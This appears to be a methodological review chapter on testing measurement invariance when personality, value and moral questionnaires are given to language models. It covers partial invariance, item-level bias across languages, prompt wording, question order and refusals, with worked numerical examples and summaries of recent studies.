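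### Partial invariance

If the same-structure model fits but a later step fails, only a few items may be responsible. The analyst can let those items differ between the groups and keep the others equal, which is called partial invariance. Cipriani and colleagues meant something different when they reported "partial support" for equal loadings in Study 2, where one fit index passed and the other failed.

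In the invented example, suppose letting the third benevolence item have its own intercept in each group raises the CFI from 0.900 to 0.937. The new CFI is within 0.010 of the equal-loadings model's CFI, so the analyst can compare the groups' benevolence using the other two items as anchors. Suppose all loadings are 1 and the averages are as follows.

| Benevolence item | People | Model | Difference |
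|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 1.0 |

With the first two items as anchors, the factor model estimates that the language model is 0.2 points more benevolent than people. Averaging all three items gives a difference of 0.47, so the researcher should report the factor model's estimate instead of the usual questionnaire score.

The estimate depends on choosing the right anchors. If the third item were the right anchor and the other two understated the difference, the true gap would be 1.0. Which items are the right anchors cannot be determined from the data alone, so the analyst relies on the assumption that most items work the same way in both groups. That assumption is less safe for language models than for two groups of people, because a response bias can affect every item.

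Analysts commonly require at least two items per trait to have equal parameters across groups. The PVQ-RR has three items per value, so one can be allowed to differ. The PVQ-21 has only two for most values, which rules out partial invariance for those values. Searching for items to release also risks fitting noise, but a researcher can easily generate a second set of model answers, recruit or set aside more people, and check whether the same items differ again.

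### Differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that respondents with the same trait level answer an item differently depending on their group. Testing for it takes one item at a time. For a benevolence item, the analyst can calculate each respondent's average over the other benevolence items, called the rest score, and fit a regression to both groups:

answer = a + b × rest score + c × group + d × rest score × group

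The regression predicts the answer to an item from the rest score (the score on the scale's other items), the group, and the product of the two. The group variable is 0 for people and 1 for the model, its coefficient is c, and the coefficient of the product is d. If c is 0.6 and d is zero, the model answers 0.6 points higher than people with the same rest score, which corresponds to a difference in intercepts. If d is not zero, the gap changes with the rest score, which corresponds to a difference in loadings. For ordered answers, analysts use an ordinal version of the regression.

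Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can identify the items that cause a failure of invariance, and it needs fewer respondents than a factor model of the whole questionnaire. It matches respondents on the rest score, their score on the scale's other items, which has to measure the same trait in both groups. If the model's answers to different items are uncorrelated, as with independent runs, respondents with equal rest scores are not matched on any trait. With the PVQ-RR, the match is also rough because the rest score comes from only two items.

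The method is standard in educational testing, but studies of model-generated answers often omit it. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a benchmark that compares such answers with human ones, reports that it did not test for differential item functioning (DIF) between demographic groups or establish invariance between the human and model answers.

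DIF analysis can also miss response bias. Suppose a model has a benevolence of 3.2 and a bias that adds 0.8 to every answer. If all the items are forward-keyed, it averages 4.0 on each item and on the rest score, so the analysis matches it with people whose benevolence is 4.0. Those people also average 4.0 on each item, so no item shows DIF.

Multi-group CFA has the same weakness. If all the loadings are similar, a constant shift on every item can be fitted as a higher average trait, and the equal-intercepts step passes. Scalar invariance on the Portrait Values Questionnaire would therefore not rule out that the language model favours high numbers. With balanced keying, both methods can detect the bias, because the same language model would score 0.8 higher than people with the same balanced score on forward-keyed items and 0.8 lower on reverse-keyed items after flipping.

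### The test's place in Lin's workflow

Lin's workflow for psychological research with language models has six stages, and invariance testing belongs to the second, in which researchers validate the instrument before running experiments. They first adapt the items and check that scores are stable across repeated runs and equivalent wordings. They then examine the factor structure and, if they plan to compare groups, test for invariance.

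How much evidence of invariance a study needs depends on what it uses the model for. Lin does not require invariance for a model that serves as a research tool, such as a text classifier. Lin considers comparing different models as demanding as comparing a model with people if the researcher claims that the models share a construct.

Lin also warns against counting repeated answers from one model as independent respondents, and recommends treating results from fewer than five independent models as descriptions of those models only.

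A study can continue even if the questionnaire fails the test. Lin notes that a poor factor structure may mean that the questionnaire format suits models badly, and suggests redesigning it around choices in concrete scenarios. Lin would use the human name of a trait only where equivalence has been demonstrated. Otherwise, a score on conscientiousness items would be called something like "response-organization tendency", which describes the measured behaviour.

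## Testing invariance across languages

A researcher who gives one model the same questionnaire in English and Spanish can compare the two groups of answers with the invariance tests used to compare a model with people. A failed test is harder to explain when comparing languages, because the items, the answer options and the model's behaviour all change at once. When people and a model answer the same English items and one item functions differently, the cause must lie in the respondents.

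### What changes in a translation

Translation most obviously changes the wording of the items. A translator may pick a milder or stronger word, which moves an item's intercept, or a word with a slightly different meaning, which can also change its loading.

Changing the language can also affect a model's answers to every item, even if the translation is perfect. Most models' training data contains far more English than any other language, so in Arabic or Swahili a model may follow instructions less reliably or lean towards different answer options.

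A model can also express different traits in different languages because it associates each language with a culture. Much of the Spanish text about family or religion comes from Spanish-speaking countries, and a model questioned in Spanish may answer more like the people who wrote it. The gap in scores between languages would then reflect a real difference in the expressed trait, not a failure of invariance.

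Finally, the response labels change. "Very much like me" has no exact counterpart in many languages, and a milder label is easier to choose. Suppose that a model leans towards benevolence and power equally strongly in two languages. On a benevolence item in English, it chooses "somewhat like me" (4) with a probability of 0.2, "like me" (5) with 0.6 and "very much like me" (6) with 0.2, which gives an average of 5.0. In the other language, the top label is closer to "much like me", and half of the 5s become 6s:

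0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.3

On a power item, the model chooses 2 or 3 with equal probability and never chooses a label near the top of the scale, so it averages 2.5 in both languages. The gap between benevolence and power grows from 2.5 in the first language to 2.8 in the second, so a researcher would report that the model puts more weight on caring for others in the second language. Ipsative centring does not change this gap.

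### Designs that separate the changes

Each design below changes one of these things while holding others fixed.

| Design | What changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent translations into the same language | Item wording, and often the labels | Whether one translator's choices cause the gap |
| A paraphrase in the original language | Item wording | How far scores move with no change of language |
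| Item language crossed with prompt language | Each of the two separately | Whether the gap follows the items or the instructions |
| Personas from different countries in one language | Culture | How far a named culture moves the answers |
| Translated items with English or purely numerical labels | Labels | Whether the answer options cause the gap |
| Human answers to each language version | The respondents | Whether the same items also behave differently in people |

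Human data are the most useful addition, but also the most expensive. If Spanish speakers score higher on an item than English speakers with the same trait level, the wording is a likely cause, since the model's training can't explain a difference between groups of people. Culture could also be the cause, because the two groups grew up in different places. Having bilingual people answer both versions mostly avoids this problem.

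A researcher can build these designs into a multi-group CFA by randomly assigning half of the personas to each item language. The persona descriptions should stay in one language at first, so that only the items and their labels change.

### The human record

Survey researchers have run invariance tests on people's answers for decades. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested the PVQ-21 on 39,596 people in 20 countries who took part in the European Social Survey in 2002 and 2003. Teams in each country had translated the items using a common procedure. Configural and metric invariance held across all 20 countries, but scalar invariance, which is needed to compare average scores, held only for subsets of them.

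Davidov and colleagues allowed an item to load on a second value if the data supported it, as long as the same extra loading applied in every country. Researchers who compare models against their result should make the same allowance.

*A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements* (Davidov, 2008) repeated the analysis with the survey's next round, from 2004 and 2005. Average values were again comparable only across a subset of countries. But within each of 19 countries, metric and scalar invariance held between the two rounds. The questionnaire can therefore give comparable averages when the country and its language stay the same, which suggests that translation, culture or habits of answering cause the failures between countries.

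Value indices from the World Values Survey have a weaker record of invariance. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, which found that the survey's value orientations lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Didenko and colleagues describe a similar result from Sokolov for the survey's index of emancipative values, which covers autonomy, choice, equality and political voice. Only the choice part, which covers matters such as abortion and divorce, was equivalent across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, disputes that comparisons need such strict invariance.

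These results also matter for studies that question a model in English only. Wightman and colleagues asked ten models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, including the PVQ-21, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. To score alignment on a question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of answer options and subtracted the result from 1. If the wording in one country raises people's answers to a six-option item by 0.6, their alignment with the model on that item changes by up to 0.1. The ten models' overall scores ranged only from about 0.58 to 0.75. Wightman and colleagues found that a respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in alignment as 15 social and demographic variables together, but part of the country effect could come from the questionnaire.

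### Shifts in average scores

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave six models 21 psychological scales in eight languages, with 777 questions and 112 subscales in total. The researchers translated the scales by machine, and two of them checked a sample of the translations. For each subscale, they divided the average difference from the English score by the highest possible score. On 43 of the 112 subscales, deviations from English reached between 5% and 20.2%, or about 0.25 to 1 point on a 5-point scale.

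The smaller deviations are weak evidence of real differences between languages. Xie and colleagues added a short role-playing instruction to make the models answer at all, and that instruction alone moved scores by an average of 3.3% upwards or 2.1% downwards. Seven languages are also compared with English on each subscale, so some deviations of 5% are likely to appear by chance or because of a single odd translation.

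The largest deviation was in Arabic, where the models scored 20.2% higher on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. They also scored 6.7% higher on interest in religious activities, which belongs to a different questionnaire. Because two separate scales moved in the same direction, a culture evoked by Arabic is a better explanation than a mistake in translating one item. But the Arabic word for God may carry associations that the English word lacks, and one translation can't separate that effect from culture. Xie and colleagues show only that scores shift, which can happen even if invariance holds.

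The same limit applies to an older study, *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024), which gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 100 times in each of eight languages. Aksoy used the official translations of the items and machine-translated the instructions and answer labels, which native speakers then checked. The differences between languages were highly significant, which means only that they exceed the sampling noise between repeated runs.

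Aksoy notes that the MFQ-2's developers demonstrated measurement invariance in people, based on studies of 25 populations. Those studies do not establish invariance in models, and the models' scores give reason to doubt it. Aksoy compared a Western group of languages (English, French, Spanish and Russian) with Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo both scored higher in the Western group on all six moral foundations, by averages of 0.45 and 0.44 points respectively on the 5-point scale.

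Every MFQ-2 item is forward-keyed, so a response bias that varies with language would produce this result, and milder labels could do the same. Llama's care score was 0.45 points higher in the Western languages, and centring would remove that difference. GPT-4o-mini's care score, however, was 0.37 points higher in the Western languages, while its equality score was 0.48 points lower. A bias that moves every answer in the same direction cannot explain that, although the wording of particular items could.

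### Official, machine and paraphrased versions

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) varied the wording and the language separately, using the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large answered each statement four times in English, Spanish and French, with every statement in a separate request.

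The economic score is the sum of points from 18 items, divided by 8, plus a constant. GPT-3.5 scored −5.651 in English and −3.526 in the official Spanish version. The Spanish score is 2.125 further to the right, a difference of 17 points before the division. If moving from "disagree" to "agree" on a typical item were worth 5 points, three or four changed answers would be enough to produce this difference.

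Levy Yeyati and colleagues then reworded all the versions by machine-translating them into German and back. With the reworded questionnaires, the Spanish–English difference was −0.031, or a quarter of a point in the sum. A researcher using the official versions would report that GPT-3.5 is more right-wing in Spanish, while one using the reworded versions would report no difference.

A second translation can check the first, but it doesn't test the original wording. An independent Spanish translation made with DeepL worded 55 of the 62 items differently from the official version, yet GPT-3.5's shift from English was still 2.656. Both Spanish versions have the same English baseline, so if the English wording pulls GPT-3.5 to the left, both comparisons contain that error. Rewording the English questionnaire by translating it into German and back moved four of the five models to the right on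 the economic axis by 0.9 to 2.5 units, and the Spanish–English shift fell by 0.9 to 2.2 units for four models. This makes the English wording a likely explanation but does not confirm it, because the researchers collected responses to the versions in separate sessions and translating through German can change a statement's meaning.

A second instrument helps to show whether a shift comes from the model or from the questionnaire. GPT-3.5's scores did not move to the right in Spanish on the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, which is evidence against Spanish making the model more right-wing. Mistral Large's scores moved to the left in Spanish on both this test and the Political Compass. They also moved left with the reworded Political Compass (−1.562) and, less reliably, with the independent translation (−1.188). This makes a real difference in the expressed trait more plausible, though a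 response bias specific to Spanish could still contribute.

GPT-3.5's largest shift was in French, where it moved 4.781 units to the right and 4.179 towards the authoritarian end, leaving it near zero on both axes. Its French results also shifted in the same directions with the independent translation and the reworded version. A position near the centre may reflect moderate opinions, but it could also come from answers that depend little on the items' content. GPT-3.5's answers to the two French translations correlated at only 0.83 across items, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for nearly every other combination of model and language.

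The shifts also differed across the five models. In Spanish, GPT-3.5 shifted 2.125 to the right, Mistral Large shifted 1.719 to the left and Qwen-2.5 did not move. Between four and five of the ten pairwise rankings reversed relative to English, depending on the language and the axis. None would have reversed if the translation had added the same amount to every model's score, and two unrelated rankings would differ on five pairs on average.

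The score changes behind these reversals are less dramatic than the number of reversals. In English, the economic scores of the three GPT models lie within 0.07 of each other, so their order means little. All four reversals on the economic axis in Spanish involve Mistral Large, which went from the most right-leaning of the five models to the most left-leaning.

Didenko and colleagues found more stable rankings. They gave eleven models 225 scenarios in English and in Russian translation, each offering a choice between two actions. The models' rankings in the two languages agreed more than expected by chance, but such rankings can still disagree about the order of many pairs of models. In the group's earlier study with a different benchmark, one model's answers often varied more between languages than different models' answers varied within one language.

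Other studies that Levy Yeyati and colleagues review differ on the size of the effect. Helwe and colleagues gave machine-translated versions of the Political Compass to 15 models in 33 languages. Changing the language spread a model's positions about two and a half times as widely as assigning it different nationalities. Weeber and colleagues used 239 statements from voting advice tools and found negligible overall differences between five Western European languages. They had first dropped the nine of their 15 models that failed robustness checks. The two results may be compatible if the models that answer inconsistently within a language also shift most between languages.

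Levy Yeyati and colleagues state that they did not run a full test of measurement invariance. Their main results are shifts in scores, but the rewording and the second instrument show that some of those shifts come from particular items and not from the political leaning the items are meant to measure.

### Crossing item language with persona language

Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, varied the language of the items separately from the language of the rest of the prompt. They tested JEV, a TypeSafe model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of generating text. JEV answered the 24 items of the Values Survey Module 2013, which measures Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, such as individualism and power distance (acceptance of unequal power). It answered without a persona and as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas matched on age and gender.

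The researchers expressed the difference between the Saudi and American personas as a share of the published difference between the two countries. A share of 100% means that the personas differ as much as the countries do, measured along the direction in which the countries differ.

| Language of the persona description | English items | Arabic items |
|---|---|---|
| English | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| Arabic | 97.2% | 70.2% |

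Switching the items from English to Arabic lowers the share by 31.9 points in the first row and 27.0 in the second, an average of 29.5. Switching the persona description from English to Arabic lowers it by 6.3 and 1.4 points, an average of 3.9, with an interval that includes zero. The loss therefore comes mainly from the language of the items.

Unlike a comparison of averages, this design gives evidence about the construct. Each percentage is based on a difference between personas that answered the same items in the same language, so the intercepts cancel. The answers change less between personas in Arabic, as they would if the loadings were smaller in that language, which would violate metric invariance.

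Two items account for much of the loss on their dimensions. The power distance index subtracts 25 times the average answer to a statement that organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses. In English, the Saudi personas' answers were 0.30 points closer to "strongly agree" than the American personas', which adds 7.5 points to the difference in power distance. In Arabic, the gap on this item was zero. The total difference fell from 36.8 to 26.0, so this item accounts for 7.5 of the 10.8 points lost. For uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity), the contribution of a statement about never breaking an organisation's rules fell by 25 × 0.48 = 12 points, but the total difference fell by only 10.3 because other items moved the other way.

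A general weakness in Arabic would probably have reduced the differences more evenly, so these losses suggest that the wording of particular items caused them. The agree–disagree labels may also have contributed, since both statements use them and they were always in the same language as the items. But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because the difference in individualism also shrank, from 73.6 to 54.1 points, and its four items ask about importance instead of agreement.

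Asseri and Asseri also found that JEV was less confident in Arabic in their main set-up, but this is unlikely to explain the size of the national difference. Flatter probabilities do pull average answers towards the middle of the scale, which shrinks the differences between personas. But when the researchers wrote the persona description and the items in different languages, confidence tended to depend on the language of the description, while the size of the national difference depended on the language of the items.

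Arabic did not seem to evoke Saudi culture. On a scale from JEV's American personas (0) to its Saudi personas (1), its answers without a persona lay at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. This result covers only one model and two countries, and many other countries also use Arabic. Asseri and Asseri had only one official Arabic translation, so they could not tell whether the weaker response comes from Arabic itself or from the translator's choices. A next step would be to test an independent Arabic translation, and to paraphrase the English items to check whether their wording also affects the results.

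### Whether item parameters carry over

The largest test of item behaviour across languages used questions with correct answers. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, collected answers from 102 models to 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, and from 103 models to 400 exam questions in seven languages. Each model counted as one respondent. They analysed the answers with item response theory, which predicts the probability that a respondent answers an item correctly:

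probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates strong from weak respondents. Difficulty corresponds roughly to an intercept with the sign reversed, and discrimination to a loading.

Dhar and colleagues estimated these parameters separately in each language and compared the item rankings. The difficulty rankings were fairly similar across languages, with an average rank correlation of about 0.5 on both tests, but the discrimination rankings were barely related, with an average of about 0.1. To rule out noisy estimates as the cause, they split the models into two halves and estimated the parameters in each. The two sets of estimates agreed strongly within each language.

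They then tested whether individual items were harder or easier than in English after allowing for the overall difficulty of each language. To put the languages on one scale, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least as anchors. On average, 48.3% of the maths items and 31.8% of the exam items showed such a difference, known as differential item functioning. Among the maths items, the average shift was 1.14 on the difficulty scale. An increase in difficulty of that size would lower a model's chance of solving a problem from 50% in English to 24%.

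Low agreement on discrimination is closer to a failure of metric invariance than to a shift in averages. It means an item that separates strong from weak models in English may not do so in Swahili. In people, the PVQ-21 showed the opposite pattern, with comparable loadings but intercepts that often differed. The two results are not directly comparable, because rank correlations measure similarity and don't test equality, and because loadings are harder to estimate from about 100 models than from the thousands of people who answer a national survey.

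These are tests of ability, so applying the result to values is an extrapolation, and probably an optimistic one. Difficulty was more stable across languages for science and medical questions than for business, humanities and social science questions, and value items depend on culture at least as much as the latter group. The models were all open-weight systems with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle translation better.

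The design would suit a value questionnaire. One hundred models would answer the PVQ-RR in each language, and the analyst would compare the loadings for each value across languages. The main obstacle would be detecting response bias, because the PVQ-RR, unlike a maths test, has no correct answers, and it also has no reverse-keyed items.

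## Testing invariance across prompts

Two prompts in the same language can differ in a single detail, such as whether the answer options have numbers or letters, while two language versions of a questionnaire differ in almost everything a model reads. Meredith's definition also applies to prompts, because the prompt can be the variable that sorts respondents into groups.

A researcher could test for invariance across prompts with multi-group CFA by randomly assigning personas to prompts. Most studies have instead changed the prompt and measured how far the answers moved. This shift is hard to interpret on its own because a prompt can change the trait that a model expresses, which invariance allows, or how the items relate to that trait, which invariance rules out. Survey researchers know which changes in how questions are presented tend to affect people's answers and which do not. *Do LLMs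 exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested both kinds of change on nine models. All nine changed their answers significantly after edits that tend not to affect people's answers.

### Reading a change between two prompts

If a questionnaire has reverse-keyed items, the equations for detecting acquiescence also work for changes. For raw answers, before any flipping:

change in trait = (change in forward mean − change in reverse mean) / 2

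change in bias = (change in forward mean + change in reverse mean) / 2

Suppose a model answers four forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed agreeableness items on a 5-point scale. Under prompt A, it averages 3.8 on the forward-keyed items and 2.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. The table shows some possible results under prompt B.

| Under prompt B | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias | Reading |
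|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0.2 | Same as prompt A |
| Both means rise by 0.4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 | Response bias moved |
| Forward rises by 0.4, reverse falls by 0.4 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 | The expressed trait moved |
| Only forward rises by 0.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | Trait and bias each moved by 0.2 |
| Single items move in unrelated ways | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0.2 | The items no longer share a construct |

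In the last row, the forward-keyed items might move by +1.2, −0.8, +0.6 and −1.0, and the reverse-keyed ones by −1.1, +0.9, −0.5 and +0.7. Both means stay the same, so a researcher who looked only at trait scores would call the questionnaire stable. But the items moved by 0.88 points (root mean square), whereas sampling noise would move them by only about 0.14 if each item average came from 25 runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. A change in the trait would push all the forward-keyed items one way and all the reverse-keyed items the other, and a change in bias would push all eight the same way, so scattered movement must come from the items themselves. If only one or two items scatter, the analyst can free their intercepts and keep the rest as anchors, but if nearly all of them do, no items are left to anchor the comparison.

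Under this diagnostic, random answering can look like a change in the trait. A model that averages 4.2 on forward-keyed items and 1.8 on reverse-keyed items under prompt A, but answers at random under prompt B, will average about 3 on both kinds of item under prompt B. The equations then give a fall in the trait from 4.2 to 3. A researcher can check for this by testing whether personas that differed under prompt A still differ under prompt B. The diagnostic also can't be used with the Portrait Values Questionnaire or the Moral Foundations Questionnaires, because they have no scored reverse-keyed items.

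### Labels, wording and scale direction

In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) turned 39 instruments into 693 yes/no questions for 17 models and varied the prompt's formatting. When they added one space after the prompt's final colon, Falcon-7B's share of valid answers fell from 100% to zero. GPT-4 kept between 88% and 95% of its answers across the formatting changes.

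Shu and colleagues also reversed the order of the options, replaced "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false", and rewrote each statement to mean its opposite. Most models kept most of their answers when the order or labels changed. When the meaning was reversed, 10 of the 15 models switched their answer about half the time or less, no better than chance. A model that always answers "yes" passes the first two tests and fails the third, so stability under reordering is weak evidence without reverse-keyed items. All the models did worse on opposites written without a negation word than on those with one. This is relevant to Meyer and colleagues' results, because they could not fully exclude that response bias arises when models miss opposites such as "quiet" and "talkative". However, the models Shu and colleagues tested are now old, and the three that passed all the consistency tests included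 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, compared the prompt choices with each other. They gave the BFI-44 to 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each of five personas, they used five versions each of the persona description, task instruction, item and option symbols (such as 1–5, I–V or A–E), all meant to be equivalent. They wrote the persona versions themselves and took the others from published research. Combining them gives 5⁴ = 625 prompts per item and persona.

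The study measured how far apart the answers were with the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves along the scale. If half of a model's probability shifts from option 3 to option 4, the distance is 0.5. The average distance between answers to two equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 across the models. For most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols changed the answers more than paraphrasing the item or the persona did.

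Schwager and colleagues then measured what share of the explained variation came from these choices rather than from the five personas. If the personas explain 20% of the variation in an item and the four other choices explain 30%, the artifact share is 30 / (20 + 30) = 60%. This share exceeded 50% for some items even in the 14-billion-parameter models. Like the bias share, it depends on the sample, and five more sharply contrasting personas would have lowered it. The study also does not cover large proprietary models. Qwen models reacted more to the instruction and Llama models to the option symbols, so a single prompt could favour one family over another on the same questionnaire.

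Reversing the direction of the scale tests for a preference for high numbers or late options. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reversed the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with options numbered 0 to 3, so that a higher number meant less depression. Once the answers were converted back to the standard scale, GPT-4o mini and a Llama model scored significantly lower than on the standard version, and a Qwen model scored slightly higher. A preference for high numbers or late options would produce the first two results, because it raises the depression score on the standard version and lowers it on the reversed one.

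That test changed numbers and positions together, so it cannot separate their effects. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) makes this possible by including prompts that reverse the number codes and the agreement words separately. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) instead lists the answer options without numbers or letters, asks each item once in each order, and averages the two answers.

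*Who is ChatGPT?* (2023), however, cites two earlier studies in which OpenAI models gave reliable scores despite rephrased questions, reordered options or translated items. These findings can be compatible with the contrary ones, because a scale's average can stay stable while the answers to its individual items change.

### Question order and conversation history

If a model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation, each answer can influence the next. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave models the BFI-44 and a 27-item questionnaire on dark traits, with the questions in 250 random orders. They set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all sampling noise, and asked the questions one at a time in a single conversation.

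Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points per question. The BFI-44 has about nine items per trait, so a standard deviation of 0.3 per item gives a trait score a standard deviation of about 0.3 / √9 = 0.1 if the items vary independently, but 0.3 if they vary together. The larger figure exceeds the 0.17 points that separated typical models in Zierahn and colleagues' sample. Tosato and colleagues compared the models with human averages and spreads, but not with how much a person's answers change when they retake the questionnaire, so it isn't clear how much models and people differ in consistency.

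They also tested several remedies:

- **Removing the conversation history.** This made answers more stable in 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less stable in four larger ones.
- **Rewriting items for language models.** "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The answers varied about as much as before, so human-specific wording does not explain the instability.
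- **Letting the model reason first.** Variation between runs usually increased, although the models assigned higher probabilities to the words they produced. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time and then answers accordingly.

Paraphrasing each item added significant variation only in the four largest models, possibly because the smaller models already varied so much with question order that rewording made little difference.

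*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave the Big Five Inventory to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, with 20 runs each. Changing the temperature or the reasoning effort altered the variance of the trait scores, but their averages stayed largely the same.

### Socially desirable answers as items accumulate

Conversation length can also change average scores. In Salecha and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 answered a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, each in a new session. From the smallest batch size to the largest, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the shift averaged 1.20 human standard deviations. When the batch size rose from 1 to 10, Llama 3's scores shifted by 0.98 standard deviations and Llama 2's by 0.18.

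Salecha and colleagues attribute this to the model inferring that it is taking a personality test. Given five random questions from the questionnaire, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4 one question at a time but told it that this was a Big Five survey, its scores shifted about as much as when it saw five questions at once. This is their best evidence, because earlier answers cannot influence a model that sees only one question. Paraphrasing the items and randomizing their order gave similar shifts.

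*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) tested for the same effect in four questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 answered as "a random member of the public", either with each item in a separate request or with all the items together. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly more socially desirable when the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's depression score, for example, fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27.

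However, the answers to items asked separately may be less meaningful. The depression questionnaire has nine items scored from 0 to 3, so a model that chose at random between the two middle options would average 13.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. GPT-4o averaged 13.50 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and o1's figures were nearly the same. When the items appeared together, scores were closer to the published population averages in 15 of the 16 combinations. A prompt about a random member of the public should produce scores near those averages, whether or not desirability played a part. O'Malley suggests midpoint answers as a possible explanation but notes that they do not fit the alcohol questionnaire, where the GPT-4o models scored near the bottom of the scale and the o1 models above the middle.

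Salecha and colleagues' results can be read in a similar way, since GPT-4's scores for single items ranged from 2.87 to 3.64, near the midpoint of 3. The model may give a noncommittal answer to a single item without context, and a longer questionnaire may then bring out a profile that happens to be desirable. Scores from one item per conversation are therefore not necessarily the model's true scores, and different scores from longer questionnaires are not necessarily distorted.

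Instructed faking, a standard method in research on people, could help. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) asks personas either to answer honestly or to make a really good impression. Giving the second instruction to a model without a persona would show how far desirability can move each scale. Scores from a neutral prompt would be suspect if they were already close to the faked ones.

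### Refusals and missing answers

A prompt can also change which items a model answers. When Xie and colleagues gave models human questionnaires without further instructions, 70% of answers were valid on average, but only 50% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were. A short instruction to answer as someone taking a psychological test raised the average to 90%. They report that this instruction shifted scores slightly, but they compared only the items that models answered both with and without it. They did not measure its effect on the items that models had refused.

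Missing answers are rarely spread evenly. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models and retried when a model did not choose a valid option. After the retries, 13.3% of the items had no valid answer, and the share ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek V3.2. Two extraversion scales lacked 25% and 36% of their answers, while scales on social dominance and moral disengagement lacked less than 3.4%. Shao and colleagues suggest that models more readily judge a statement about right and wrong than describe themselves, and they treat the pattern of missing answers as a measurement in itself.

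Researchers have handled these gaps in different ways, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a model's extraversion is 3.0 and its response bias is 0.6, so it scores 3.6 on each of five forward-keyed items and 2.4 on each of five reverse-keyed items after flipping. If it refuses three of the reverse-keyed items and the scorer averages the rest, its score is (5 × 3.6 + 2 × 2.4) / 7 = 3.26, higher than the 3.0 it would get by answering every item. Recording refusals as the midpoint, as Sühr and colleagues did with invalid replies, moves scores toward the midpoint instead. A model that averages 4.5 on seven items and refuses three would get 4.05.

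Tosato and colleagues discarded every run that contained an invalid answer. If each of the 44 items had a 1% chance of an invalid answer, this rule would discard about 36% of runs. O'Malley asked again until the model gave a number, which may record an unusual answer from a model that normally declines. Whatever the method, a comparison between two prompts should at least use only the items that the model answered under both and report the refusal rate for each.

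### When a persona changes the score

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured how much personas move answers to the MFQ-30. They gave 15 models 100 persona descriptions and asked each of the 30 items ten times per persona, with one item per request and a temperature of 0.1. From the answers, on a scale from 0 to 5, they calculated two numbers for each model:

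robustness = 1 / (standard deviation of repeated answers, averaged over personas and items)

susceptibility = standard deviation of the personas' average answers, averaged over items

Robustness ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These values correspond to typical variations of 0.30 and 0.009 points between repeated answers. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04 points, so changing the persona moved every model's answers more than repeating the question did. Robustness and susceptibility were almost uncorrelated across models (−0.03).

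"Robustness" here means only that a model gives the same answer to the same prompt. Costa and colleagues did not vary the wording of the questions, so a score of 108 does not show that a model would give the same answers to paraphrased questions. The measure also rises without limit as the temperature approaches 0. Costa and colleagues attribute differences in robustness to post-training, because model family explained 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness. That is plausible, but models in the same family may also share pre-training data.

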